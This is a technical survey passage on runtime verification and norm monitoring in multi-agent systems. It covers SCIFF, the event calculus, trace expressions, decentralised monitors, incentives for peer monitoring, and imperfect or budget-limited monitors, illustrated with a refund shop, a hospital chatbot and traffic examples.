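Chesani relates E to obligation and EN to prohibition in deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. The negation of EN is an explicit permission, which agents rarely need because anything the rules do not forbid is allowed. The negation of E is weaker than a prohibition, because the manager may still refuse when a refusal is merely not expected, but not when it is expected that there is no refusal. *Expressing and Verifying Business Contracts with Abductive Logic Programming* proposes writing contracts in the SCIFF language and also notes the link with deontic logic.

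The parallel is incomplete. SCIFF has no separate notion of institutional power, the authority that makes a manager's approval valid but not a customer's, so whoever writes the rules has to name the right sender. SCIFF also reports a violation when rules contradict each other, whereas a human judge would probably find the contract at fault. If one constraint requires a confirmation and another forbids it, no record can comply, whatever the agents do.

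Contracts also specify what should happen after a breach. In SCIFF, a violated expectation makes its branch fail, so the violation cannot trigger a further duty, such as compensation. Some of the same researchers therefore developed a second approach, which records the current state of each obligation.

### Commitments with deadlines

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*, write an obligation as a social commitment, C(debtor, creditor, property). The debtor owes it to the creditor to make the property true. To track how commitments change, they use the event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. It describes the world through fluents, facts that events start and end. Its main rule is

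holds_at(F, T) ← initiates(Event, F, T0), T0 < T, ¬clipped(T0, F, T)

A fluent F is true at time T if an event started it at an earlier time T0 and no known event has ended it since.

Suppose the payments agent has five minutes to issue a refund once it accepts the order. Accepting at minute 10 creates a commitment to the customer with the property e(11, 15), refunded. The letter e means the refund must happen at some time between minutes 11 and 15. The fluent "this commitment is active" starts at minute 10. A refund at minute 13 ends that fluent and starts "this commitment is satisfied". If minute 15 passes without a refund, the commitment is violated.

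Agents may also end a commitment by cancelling it, releasing the debtor from it, or replacing it with one that has a different debtor or creditor. Some commitments are conditional. For example, a seller may commit to deliver goods if the customer pays. The payment then creates an ordinary commitment to deliver. If the customer doesn't pay in time, the conditional commitment expires.

Chesani and colleagues note that a commitment without a deadline can never be violated while the system is running. The same is true of the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every refund. Even with a deadline, a monitor that responds only to events won't detect that time has run out until the next event, so a quiet system needs regular messages from a clock.

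Chesani and colleagues illustrate the framework with a car rental contract. The agency promises that the car will work throughout the rental. They mark this property with u instead of e because it must be true at every moment in that period. If the car breaks down, the agency normally has two days to replace it and owes the customer $20 for each day it is late, so the total is unknown until the new car arrives. Older frameworks could not express this commitment because they treated each property as a fixed statement with no variables. In the new framework, violation is a fluent, so other rules can refer to it and create a duty to compensate.

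Researchers usually assumed that only an agent's own actions could make it a debtor. Chesani and colleagues let the designer decide whose actions can do this, and give the example of a father who orders his son to do his homework. This freedom is risky in an open system, where a customer could award itself a refund if a message from its agent could create a debt for the payments agent.

### The reactive event calculus

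The original event calculus suits finished records better than live ones, because each new event requires recomputing everything from the beginning. Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues (2012), in *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications*, avoid this by storing the intervals during which each fluent has been true. A new event usually affects only a few of these intervals. They built two versions, one on top of SCIFF and one in ordinary Prolog, the most widely used logic programming language.

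The SCIFF version inherits SCIFF's soundness and, if the rules are acyclic, its completeness and termination. Bragaglia and colleagues also cite a proof that its answers are irrevocable if events arrive in order and the rules depend only on the present and past. Later events can then extend the stored intervals but never revise them. However, the SCIFF version slows down badly on long records.

The Prolog version is much faster, but formal results about it are hard to prove because of how it adds and deletes stored facts. When an event arrives late, it discards everything it recorded after the time of that event and replays the later events. The researchers tested it with ten rules, four types of event and three fluents, letting events arrive up to about 30 or 60 places out of order. It was several orders of magnitude faster than the cached event calculus, an earlier system that also stored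 intervals.

Users can run either version through jREC, a Java program that displays the fluents on a timeline. In one example, a seller must send a receipt between 20 and 40 time units after a payment. If the payment comes at time 5, a receipt at time 25 complies with the rule and one at time 55 violates it. In another, a seller who misses the deadline for a receipt must send one with a discount. Chesani, Mello and colleagues also demonstrated a tool for tracking commitments in *A REC-Based Commitment Tracking Tool*. But the 2012 article on commitments acknowledges that they had yet to appear in concrete applications after more than a decade of research.

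### Is there still a way to reach the goal?

*Monitoring Agents using Declarative Planning* (Dix, Eiter and colleagues, 2003) has the designer describe a shared goal and the effects of each message instead of writing rules of conduct. A program called a planner then finds the acceptable plans, which are sequences of actions that reach the goal. The monitor reads the message log and eliminates every plan that does not begin with the messages sent so far. If no plan remains, or if the agents are silent for too long, the monitor reports the message where the trouble began and the plans that were possible before it.

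In one example, a post office has to deliver a package to a customer named Sue. Every plan begins with the same three messages: the sender has dropped off the package, an agent should add it to a database, and it has reached the distribution centre. If the log contains the arrival message but not the database message, it fits no plan, so the monitor raises an alarm and a programmer can find the faulty command.

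In another run, Sue comes to collect the package when it is already on the truck. The only remaining plan is for the truck to deliver it to her home, but she may not get back in time. The monitor raises no alarm if the designer accepts plans that might work, but if the designer accepts only plans that are certain to work, it identifies Sue's visit as the point of failure. The fault is in the design, which did not allow for the visit, rather than in the agents' conduct.

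Dix and colleagues prove that if the plans correctly describe the intended behavior, an alarm means the system does not implement it. They also prove that if the plans have a maximum length, every faulty system has at least one possible log that would reveal the fault. This is a weaker kind of completeness than SCIFF's, because the log of any particular run may not reveal the fault. Deciding whether any plan still fits is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. They report no running times, but say they had no difficulty with the scenarios they tried.

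This monitor can raise an alarm before any deadline has passed, as soon as it detects that the goal can no longer be reached. But it also treats every logged message that appears in no plan as an error, so a harmless question from Sue could trigger an alarm. It also assumes that the agents share a goal. The post office's agents do, but a customer who wants a refund and a shop that would rather not pay have no common goal.

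### Rules and state machines

One objection to SCIFF is that state machines need far less computation. The three-state machine for "no refund before an approval" looks up one transition per event, however long the record is. SCIFF took more than four minutes to check 5,000 questions and answers.

Bragaglia and colleagues defend declarative rules because they give agents more freedom. Such rules state what must or must not happen without listing every permitted sequence. The designer of an open system can't foresee every useful action, and agents that learn something new should be able to act on it. If a protocol treats every unlisted action as an error, even a polite question about delivery can violate it.

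This is a good argument against rigid protocols, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a state machine can be just as permissive. The machine for the refund rule responds only to approvals and refunds. Bauer and colleagues generate such machines automatically from LTL formulas, which are also declarative.

A better reason to use SCIFF is that it can connect data and times across messages. It can match an approval to the right order number, or start a separate five-minute deadline for each request. An ordinary finite state machine cannot do this for an unlimited number of orders. For a rule about the sequence of a few known events, SCIFF's extra overhead brings very little benefit. Trace expressions are one option in between, since they can describe protocols with variables and still let a monitor process events one at a time.

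## How does a written protocol become a running monitor?

To check whether running agents follow a protocol, a monitor needs a notation for the permitted message sequences and a procedure for checking each message as it arrives. Trace expressions, which grew out of work that began at the University of Genoa in 2012, provide both. The monitor starts with an expression for the whole protocol and, after each event, replaces it with an expression for what may happen next, so it doesn't need to store past events.

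### The notation

A trace expression describes a set of traces. Ferrando (2019), in *An Unexpected Journey*, builds trace expressions from event types, which are sets of events that the protocol treats alike. The type "approve", for example, might cover every message from the manager agent to the payments agent with a field marked "approve". There are six basic forms:

- **ε** (empty trace): nothing more happens.
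- **θ : τ** (prefix): one event of type θ, then a trace of τ.
- **τ₁ · τ₂** (concatenation): a trace of τ₁, then a trace of τ₂.
- **τ₁ ∨ τ₂** (union): a trace of τ₁ or a trace of τ₂.
- **τ₁ ∧ τ₂** (intersection): a trace that belongs to both.
- **τ₁ | τ₂** (shuffle): a trace of τ₁ and a trace of τ₂, interleaved in any way that keeps the order within each.

An expression can also refer to itself, so T = request : T describes an endless series of requests. For a single order, the refund protocol is

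Refund = request : ((approve : refund : confirm : ε) ∨ (refuse : ε))

The monitor's "next" function takes the current expression and an event and returns the expression for the rest of the run. For a prefix θ : τ, an event of type θ leaves τ. For a union, "next" tries both branches and continues with one that accepts the event. In an intersection, both sides must accept the event, while in a shuffle one side moves forward and the other stays unchanged. In a concatenation, the event normally belongs to the first part, but it can belong to the second if the first can be empty. If no rule applies, "next" fails and the monitor reports a violation.

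Here are a correct run and a faulty one:

| Run | Event | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | (approve : refund : confirm : ε) ∨ (refuse : ε) |
| 1 | approve | refund : confirm : ε |
| 1 | refund | confirm : ε |
| 1 | confirm | ε |
| 2 | request | (approve : refund : confirm : ε) ∨ (refuse : ε) |
| 2 | refund | none (violation) |

In the second run, the payments agent issues the refund too early. One branch of the union begins with an approval and the other with a refusal, so neither accepts a refund first. The first run ends at ε, which means the agents may stop there. If they had stopped just after the refund, the monitor would still have been waiting for a confirmation, and it would need a time limit to report that the confirmation was missing.

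This protocol is so strict that even a thank-you message from the customer's agent would violate it. The filter operator, θ ≫ τ, avoids this by checking only events of type θ against τ and letting all others pass. If the type "order" covers the five kinds of message in the protocol, order ≫ Refund ignores the thank-you.

### Many orders at once

Suppose the shop wants only to make sure that refunds never outnumber approvals. The shuffle operator can express this:

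Balance = ε ∨ (approve : (Balance | (ε ∨ (refund : ε))))

Each approval adds one optional refund to the expression. After three approvals and one refund, the expression allows up to two more refunds. Ferrando uses the same pattern to check that a program never removes more items from a stack than it has added.

Balance counts refunds but does not match them to orders. For that, Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2017), in *Parametric Runtime Verification of Multiagent Systems*, add variables. In ⟨N; τ⟩, the variable N takes its value from the first matching event and keeps it for the rest of τ. The shop can then write

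Shop = ε ∨ ⟨N; request(N) : (Shop | ((approve(N) : refund(N) : confirm(N) : ε) ∨ (refuse(N) : ε)))⟩

When a request for order 17 arrives, the monitor replaces N with 17 in that order's protocol, so an approval for order 17 cannot justify a refund for order 18. The monitor shuffles this protocol with a new copy of Shop, which is ready for the next request.

Ancona and colleagues tested variables on an auction in which the number of bidders was unknown until the run began. Checking time grew in proportion to the length of the trace times the number of bidders. The monitor worked with 500 bidders, but with more it began to report violations that the agents had not committed, because JADE, the platform that carried the messages, no longer delivered them in the expected order.

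These expressions describe only the order of events, so they cannot specify a deadline in minutes. *Timed Trace Expressions* (Ciccone, Ferrando and colleagues, 2019) extends the notation to handle time explicitly.

### Comparison with LTL

In *Comparing Trace Expressions and Linear Temporal Logic for Runtime Verification* (2016), Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi show that every LTL formula has a trace expression that gives the same monitoring verdict on every prefix.

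The translation starts from the kind of state machine that Bauer and colleagues generate from a formula. Each undecided state becomes a named expression, and each arrow from it becomes a prefix. An arrow to "satisfied" leads to the constant 1, which permits every trace. The translation leaves out arrows to "violated", so "next" fails at those points. For the rule (¬refund) W approve, the result is

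X = (other : X) ∨ (approve : 1)

where "other" covers every event except approvals and refunds. Ferrando proves by induction on the length of the trace that the machine and the expression always agree.

The equivalence does not extend to infinite traces. LTL can require that a confirmation eventually arrives, but a trace expression that permits waiting for any finite time also permits waiting forever. This makes no difference to a monitor, which could never reject an endless wait anyway.

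In the other direction, some trace expressions have no LTL equivalent. An LTL formula corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot count without limit, so LTL cannot express even the Balance rule. Trace expressions can also describe sets of traces that are not context-free. A context-free grammar can match one count against another, as with opening and closing brackets, but it cannot require three counts to be equal. Suppose the shop works in batches, with some number of approvals, then the same number of refunds, then the same number of confirmations:

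Batch = (approve_or_refund ≫ AR) ∧ (refund_or_confirm ≫ RC)

AR = ε ∨ (approve : (AR · (refund : ε)))

RC = ε ∨ (refund : (RC · (confirm : ε)))

AR matches refunds to approvals, RC matches confirmations to refunds, and the intersection requires both. This is Ferrando's example with the shop's events in place of the letters a, b and c.

The example also shows that a monitor can detect a violation late. Suppose the events are approve, approve, refund, confirm. The confirmation is too early because one refund is still missing. But AR does not cover confirmations, and RC has received one refund and one confirmation, so "next" accepts the event. The remaining expression cannot accept any event, and the monitor reports the violation only when another message arrives. Ferrando gives a second expression that describes the same set of traces but rejects the early confirmation immediately. As with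 SCIFF, two versions of a rule can have the same meaning but behave differently when run.

The more useful benefit is probably brevity, since few shops need to match three counts. Ferrando's example is the alternating bit protocol, in which one agent sends several kinds of message in a fixed order and waits for an acknowledgement of each kind before sending it again. The expression grows exponentially with the number of kinds if it uses only prefix and union, but linearly with intersection and filter, because the writer can then state each constraint separately.

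### What makes a monitor fast

Ferrando limits his work to expressions that meet two conditions. One is that an expression must be contractive, which means that every infinite path through it contains a prefix. The expression T = (approve : T) ∨ T fails this condition. To compute "next" for its right-hand branch, the monitor must compute "next" for T, which has the same right-hand branch, and so on forever. A prefix stops this unfolding because the monitor can compare it with the event immediately.

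An expression must also be deterministic: if the same events can lead to two different expressions, both must permit the same traces. This one fails the test:

(request : approve : ε) ∨ (request : refuse : ε)

A monitor that kept only the left-hand branch after a request would wrongly reject a refusal, so it has to track both branches. The expression request : ((approve : ε) ∨ (refuse : ε)) permits the same traces without this problem. Ferrando's translation from LTL always produces expressions that meet both conditions.

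Ancona and colleagues measured average CPU times for seven specifications, including a stack, several versions of the alternating bit protocol and one set of traces that is not context-free. For traces of about 100 to 1,000 events, the average times were no more than 6 milliseconds. According to the 2017 paper on variables, checking time grows linearly with trace length in most practical examples.

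Capturing messages can take longer than checking them. In *Distributed Runtime Verification of JADE Multiagent Systems*, Briola, Mascardi and Ancona built a monitor on JADE's sniffer, a tool that intercepts and displays messages. They wrote the protocols in a forerunner of trace expressions. In a test with 20,000 messages, the system took 0.14 milliseconds per message on its own, 1.62 with the ordinary sniffer and 1.93 with the monitor. Most of the slowdown therefore came from the sniffer, which also has to update a graphical display.

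The researchers also monitored a system that the railway company Ansaldo STS used to allocate tracks and platforms in Italian stations. The monitor raised the time per message from under 3 milliseconds to between 6.4 and 8.1 milliseconds. On a test station with six nodes, it detected the errors the researchers had deliberately put into the content or order of messages.

The JADE sniffer sometimes delivered messages out of order, which could make a correct run look faulty. Briola and colleagues therefore had the monitor collect messages for 100 milliseconds and sort them by time stamp before checking them. This prevents such false alarms as long as no message arrives more than 100 milliseconds late. But it also delays the detection of real violations, which matters if someone wants to use the monitor to stop a payment.

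### Splitting one monitor into several

A single monitor can become a bottleneck, as Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) note in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions*, a paper mainly about missing events. Projection can divide the work by giving each group of agents its own part of the protocol, but some rules are lost when the protocol is split.

Suppose agent a must write to b, and then c must write to d. If c writes first, a single monitor for all four agents detects the violation, but two monitors that each watch one pair do not:

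| Monitor | Protocol it checks | Messages it observes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agents | a to b, then c to d | c to d, then a to b | violation |
| Agents a and b | a to b | a to b | no violation |
| Agents c and d | c to d | c to d | no violation |

Projection has removed the only link between the two messages, their order. The same happens with choices. Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi (2017), in *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon*, imagine two doctoral students, Alice and Carol, running experiments. Alice asks their supervisor Dave for a meeting if the results are good, and Carol asks their colleague Bob if they are not. If both messages were sent, separate monitors for the four people would each detect no violation.

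DecAMon is an algorithm that finds which agents must share a monitor. It searches the trace expression for critical points, which are pairs of events that share no agent and that the protocol either puts one directly after the other or offers as alternatives. For each critical point, an agent from one event must share a monitor with an agent from the other. In the example with a, b, c and d, the designer can pair a or b with c or d and can give each of the other two agents its own monitor. When a protocol has several critical points, DecAMon merges groups that overlap, so if a must share with c and also with e, all three share one monitor.

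The result is a safe partition, a division of the agents into groups with one monitor each. Ferrando and colleagues prove that a single central monitor detects a violation at a critical point if and only if at least one of the separate monitors does. They ran DecAMon on eleven protocols, including these:

| Protocol | Safe partitions found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Either Alice or Carol asks for a meeting | 4 | 2 ms |
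| Alternating bit protocol, with Bob in every exchange | 1 (each agent has its own monitor) | 14 ms |
| Alternating bit protocol, with three separate pairs of agents | 16 | 8 ms |
| Three chains of messages, all to finish before three further messages, with 15 agents | 5,632 | 122 s |

Two minutes is a long time for such a small protocol, but the designer needs only one partition, and DecAMon found the first in 9 milliseconds. The designer has to run the search only once for each protocol. In the tests, monitoring time grew linearly with the length of the trace and did not depend on the number of agents.

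The refund protocol has no critical points. The manager takes part in the request, the approval and the refusal; the payments agent in the approval and the refund; and the customer's agent in the refund and the confirmation. In principle, every agent could have its own monitor. But only the customer's monitor would observe both the refund and the confirmation, and the shop cannot rely on a monitor that runs on the customer's device. To check the order of those two events without the customer's monitor, the shop would have to put the payments agent and the records agent under one monitor.

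This analysis treats each message as a single event, sent and received at the same moment. If sending and receiving are separate events, the first involves only the sender and the second only the receiver, so every message contains a critical point. In one of the paper's examples, a sends a message to b and then another to c, and all three agents must share a monitor. Ferrando and colleagues note that the designer can relax this requirement by assuming that the network is reliable, so how far the work can be divided depends on the network as well as the protocol.

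### Monitors that share observations

DecAMon's monitors never communicate, but other designs let monitors exchange what they have observed. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) gives each trace its own monitor, and the monitors communicate until they reach a single verdict. The rules they check concern several traces together. For example, a rule might require that two customers with the same complaint receive the same answer, which nobody can check from one customer's trace.

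The monitor for a and b and the monitor for c and d could detect that c had written first if they exchanged reports and could agree on the order of events. But a distributed system may have no global clock for arranging separate records into one trace, as *Runtime Verification of Interactions Using Automata* (2025) points out. Exchanging reports also adds traffic, and in an open system each monitor has to trust what the others report.

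*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) warns that splitting an LTL formula without a proper method can leave a part that no monitor can check. Suppose a shop requires that nobody ever reveals a card number and that every refund is eventually confirmed. The combined rule is monitorable because revealing a card number at any point would violate it. But a monitor that checks only the refund requirement will always give the verdict "undecided".

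### Why would one agent monitor another?

In a large open system, the operator may want the agents themselves to do the monitoring. But checking takes effort, so an agent may prefer to leave it to others. The operator cannot rely on fines to pay monitors, because an agent that owes a fine can leave and come back under another name.

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) uses tokens to reward agents for monitoring. In its example, agents post content on a website that bans abusive comments and copyrighted images. An agent pays one token to submit a post, and a volunteer may check it before it appears. If the post breaks the rules, the website discards it and gives the volunteer 1/b tokens, where b is the fraction of posts that break the rules. A check therefore earns one token on average.

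In the proposed system, agents pay one another, so the total number of tokens stays the same. The poster gives its token to a randomly chosen agent, and another randomly chosen agent with enough tokens pays the reward. If the website collected the payments and handed out the rewards instead, a lucky or unlucky series of checks would change the number of tokens in circulation. Nobody would volunteer if agents had too many tokens, and agents could not afford to post if they had too few.

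Each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, some value of k makes this strategy close to an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a very small amount by behaving differently. If agents break the rules only by accident, the volunteers catch every bad post.

If agents break the rules on purpose, perfect enforcement is impossible. If monitors caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them. Monitors would then earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would gain from bad posts again. The website can at best keep violations rare. If a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ, which is greater than 1, the website can have each post checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so its expected value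 is κ × 1/κ = 1, the same as a good post's.

If κ is 4, the website has three quarters of posts checked. If it tolerates 2% of posts being bad, it pays monitors 50 tokens for each bad post they find. It checks more often when the observed share of bad posts rises above 2% and less often when it falls below. The website needs some bad posts because the monitors would otherwise have no income.

The researchers' simulations suggest that the system stabilizes with as few as 1,000 agents. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent gains nothing by leaving and rejoining. The proof shows that a good outcome can sustain itself, but the agents may not reach it, because there is also an equilibrium in which nobody monitors. Alechina and colleagues propose that the website publish the desired strategy and ask agents to follow it, which works if enough of them do.

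The method fits a community whose members all post content and can all check it. It would not suit the refund shop, where a customer's agent lacks both the information and the standing to check the manager. The method also assumes that a monitor can establish objectively whether a post breaks the rules. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (2017), Alechina, Halpern and colleagues consider communities such as Wikipedia, where members may reasonably disagree about borderline cases. For such communities, they combine tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that reward judges by comparing their reports with others' reports.

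### The hospital-bed monitor

RV4JaCa, the monitoring system by Engelmann and colleagues, puts the Genoa group's notation to practical use in JaCaMo, a platform for building multi-agent systems. Its rules are written in RML, a language that developed from trace expressions. In the test case, a hospital employee uses a chatbot to discuss bed allocation with an assistant agent. The assistant consults other agents, including a validator that checks proposed allocations and an optimiser that suggests better ones.

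The sniffer also captures messages from the agent that represents the employee. When the RML monitor reports a violation, a separate monitor agent warns the agents involved. The warning comes after the message, so the system detects violations but does not prevent them.

Engelmann and colleagues wrote two rules. The first stops the employee from changing the subject partway through a task. For example, after the employee asks the assistant to validate an allocation and receives the result, the next request must deal with that result, such as by accepting the allocation, declining it or asking for an optimised one. The employee writes or speaks in ordinary language, and the chatbot platform Dialogflow assigns each request to a category before it reaches the agents. The monitor checks these categories, so if Dialogflow assigns the wrong one, the monitor may report a change of subject that never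 happened.

The second rule uses variables to require that the agent who is asked a question answer it before any other message is sent. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the assistant to consult the validator before replying to the employee, although the system depends on the assistant doing so. The designer could filter out messages to and from the validator, or use a shuffle to let several conversations overlap.

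Engelmann and colleagues present the case study as a proof of concept. They explain which messages would violate each rule, but they report no running times, no count of violations detected or missed, and no trial with hospital staff.

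## What can a monitor conclude when it sees only part of what happens?

Most of the monitors described so far receive every event that appears in their rules. In practice, messages may travel over unmonitored channels, and good sensors may cost too much to install everywhere. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, criticised earlier work on norms for assuming perfect monitoring. They worked out what a monitor needs to observe to detect every violation of a given norm.

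### Runs that look the same

In this theory, a run is an infinite sequence of states, and a norm is the set of runs that comply with it. A monitor is a function m that maps each run r to the set m(r) of runs it cannot rule out when r occurs. If a camera records only the first turn a car takes, m(r) contains every run with the same first turn as r.

The monitor reports a violation if every run in the set m(r) violates the norm, compliance if every run complies, and "undecided" if some runs violate it and others comply. Bauer and colleagues used "undecided" for a prefix whose verdict later events might settle. Here the verdict may stay undecided even after the whole run, because the monitor never observes the fact that would settle it.

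Bulling and colleagues define four properties:

- **Correct:** m(r) always contains r, so the monitor never rules out what really happened.
- **Sound:** whenever the monitor reports a violation, r violates the norm.
- **Complete:** whenever r violates the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- **Sufficient:** the monitor is both sound and complete.

A correct monitor is always sound because m(r) includes r, so if every run in m(r) violates the norm, r does too. A noisy camera that records a nonexistent car is not correct, and may report a violation by an innocent driver. Completeness is harder to achieve, because a single compliant run in m(r) is enough to stop the monitor from detecting a violation.

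In one of the paper's examples, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The norm is that the car from the right goes first if both are waiting, and that the two are never on the narrow stretch together. Suppose a monitor can detect only whether the car from the left got across first. The left car can get across first only if somebody broke the norm, so the monitor is sound. But it is not complete, because it misses a run in which both cars enter and leave together.

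### Two monitors that succeed together

Monitors that fail separately may be sufficient when combined. The paper's example has two facts, r and s, and a norm that exactly one of them must hold at the next step. In the refund shop, this could be a norm that the manager agent must answer a request with either an approval or a refusal, but not both. Approvals go to the payments agent and refusals to the customer's agent, so one monitor might observe only approvals and another only refusals. If a step can contain both messages, there are four possible runs:

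| Run | Manager's answer | Norm | Runs the approval monitor cannot rule out | Runs the refusal monitor cannot rule out | Runs left when combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval and refusal | violated | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1 |
| 2 | approval only | satisfied | 1, 2 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| 3 | refusal only | satisfied | 3, 4 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | neither | violated | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 4 |

Each monitor's set always contains one compliant run and one violation, so neither ever reaches a verdict. The designer combines the monitors by keeping only the runs that appear in both sets. That leaves one run in each row, and the combined monitor detects both violations.

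A single monitor that observed only whether both messages had arrived would not be sufficient. It would detect the violation in run 1 but could not distinguish run 4 from the two compliant runs. Bulling and colleagues prove that a monitor with one yes-or-no question is sufficient for a norm only if the question amounts to asking whether the agents complied. The exception is a norm that every run satisfies or every run violates. A monitor that combines n yes-or-no questions can divide the runs into as many as 2ⁿ groups, and it is sufficient if no group contains both compliant runs and violations.

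Deciding whether a monitor is sufficient is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether some combination of monitors from a given collection is sufficient. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case. LTL model checking is also PSPACE-complete. The designer has to check sufficiency only once, before the system runs.

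The check requires a model of everything the agents can do, which the designer of an open system may not have. Including too many runs in the model is safer than including too few, because a sufficient monitor remains sufficient if some modelled runs never occur, but a violating run missing from the model may look the same as a compliant one. Because the guarantee covers every run in the model, it holds even if the agents change their behavior once they learn how the monitor works.

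### The best norm that a camera can check

When no available monitor is sufficient, the designer can change the norm instead. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) shows how to replace an ideal norm with the closest one that a given monitor can check perfectly. Each norm in the paper has a condition that brings it into force, conduct that it requires or forbids, and a deadline. The monitor can answer a fixed set of yes-or-no questions about the current state, so it cannot distinguish two states that give the same answers.

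Suppose a car passes positions 1, 2 and 3 on a ring road with a limit of 60 mph. At position 2 its speed is 60, 70 or 80 mph, but the camera there detects only whether the car is going faster than 70.

| Speed | Under the 60 mph limit | Camera's answer to "faster than 70?" | Verdict on the 60 mph limit | Verdict on the replacement norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | complies | no | undecided | no violation |
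| 70 | violates | no | undecided | no violation |
| 80 | violates | yes | violation | violation |

The camera's answers divide the speeds into two groups, "60 or 70" and "80". The ideal norm forbids 70 and 80. To replace a prohibition, the method forbids only those groups that lie entirely within the forbidden set, which leaves "80". The designer could also write the limit as an obligation to drive at 60. The method then accepts every group that overlaps with the required conduct, which gives "60 or 70". Either way, the limit becomes 70 mph. (For the obligation, the paper prints the "80" group as the result. This seems to be a slip, because it contradicts the paper's own definition and would penalise drivers who keep to the limit.)

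The method adjusts the condition and the deadline similarly. For example, a replacement prohibition may take effect in fewer states and expire in more of them. Every change makes the norm harder to violate, so that nobody receives an undeserved penalty.

Alechina and her co-authors prove that the replacement is optimal among norms of this form that the monitor can check perfectly and that are violated only when the ideal norm is violated too. No other such norm detects a violation that the replacement misses. This holds for every system that fits the background facts, such as that a car has only one speed at a time. Finding the replacement can take exponential time, and the paper gives reasons to think that no method could avoid this in the worst case.

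An optimal norm can still miss most violations. If nine out of ten speeding drivers go at 70 mph, the optimal norm misses those nine. A designer might accept a few unfair fines in order to detect more violations, but the definition of "optimal" does not allow this.

The replacement can help a designer decide what to buy. A motorway authority could install a few accurate cameras to enforce the exact limit in a few places, or many cheaper ones to enforce a looser limit in more places. Alechina and colleagues also mention a university rule that students must receive proper feedback by a deadline. Software can't easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work, although a lecturer could pass that check with filler.

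The theorem holds regardless of how agents behave, but the number of undetected violations depends on their behavior. The paper argues that agents need to know which norms are actually in force to decide rationally whether to comply. For example, a driver who learns that the camera treats 60 and 70 alike has less reason to stay at 60.

### Choosing what to watch

A monitor that cannot observe everything can focus on what matters most. In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such (2016) describe a monitor that predicts agents' next actions and updates its choice of which agents to observe at every step. They report that choosing which agents to observe significantly increases the number of violations detected. In *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-agent Systems*, Criado (2018) instead chooses a fixed set of sensors before the system starts.

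The example in the 2018 paper is a smart home with three norms. Residents must not turn the thermostat up, must not turn it down, and must not open the window while the air conditioner is on. A sensor on the air conditioner costs 5 units and also covers the thermostat. A window sensor costs 1, and the budget is 5. Each set of sensors receives a score, which adds up the share of each norm's parts that the set can observe. The parts are the regulated action and the conditions that start and end the norm. Suppose a resident switches on the air conditioner, turns the thermostat up and then opens the window:

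| Sensors | Cost | Score | Thermostat violation | Window violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 1 | 1/3 | missed | missed |
| Air conditioner | 5 | 2 2/3 | detected | missed |
| Both | 6 (over budget) | 3 | detected | detected |

With only the window sensor, the monitor observes the window opening but has no evidence that the air conditioner is on. It reports a violation only if it can establish that the norm is in force. Criado proves that the monitor is sound as long as the sensors never report anything false, even if they miss things. The monitor also starts with complete information about the home and draws inferences from what it observes. For example, if the window was closed and the sensor covers every action that could open it, the monitor can infer from the absence of a report that the window is still closed.

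Finding the best set of sensors within a budget is NP-hard, so Criado uses a greedy method. It builds one set by repeatedly adding the most valuable sensor that fits the budget, builds another by choosing sensors with the most value per unit of cost, and keeps the better set. Each new sensor adds less when others already cover the same norms, and for scores with this property the method guarantees at least about 32% of the best possible score.

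In simulations, the method did far better than that guarantee. On problems small enough to compute the optimal choice of sensors, it detected 83–89% of the violations and fulfilments that the optimal choice would have detected. It detected 7–29% more than a monitor that bought the cheapest sensors first. With 100 agents and a fifth of the budget needed to buy every sensor, it could fully check 30% of the norms on average and partly check another 14%.

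Criado also compared the fixed sensors with the earlier approach of updating the choice at every step. In randomly generated systems with different budgets, the fixed sensors detected 1–4% less but needed 71–94% less time. On a set of standard planning problems, they detected at least 17% more. In most of those problems, agents could take almost any action at any moment, so their next action was hard to predict. Moving the sensors also made it harder to detect unfulfilled obligations, because a monitor has to watch for an action the whole time to establish that an agent never did it.

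The simulated agents did not react to the sensors. In the random systems they chose actions at random, and in the planning problems a planner chose actions that led to a goal. Criado notes that hackers can partly evade network monitoring, and residents of the smart home might soon notice that the window is unmonitored. A fixed set of sensors is easier to learn than a changing one, so the comparison between the two approaches could have a different result if agents tried to avoid detection.

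### What if detection deters every violation?

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, also place monitors within a budget, but assume that agents do respond to the monitors. Each norm has a number for the harm that violating it does to society. A driver in England who fails to keep left, for example, might cause 20 units of harm. Each monitor observes certain facts at a certain price, and detecting violations of one norm may require several monitors. They aim to choose a set of monitors that fits the budget and covers the norms with the greatest total harm.

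Exhaustive search failed on all but small problems, so Krzisch and colleagues tested two greedy methods. The simpler one takes the most harmful norm first and buys the cheapest monitors that cover it. The other treats monitors it has already bought as free, since one monitor may serve several norms, and next covers the norm with the most harm per unit of extra cost. This second method handled almost 300 norms in under a second and was usually more accurate than the first. Both were more accurate than a naive method that favours monitors relevant to many norms and ignores cost and harm. But the tests assumed that a monitor could always observe the state after an action, which the researchers acknowledge is a strong assumption.
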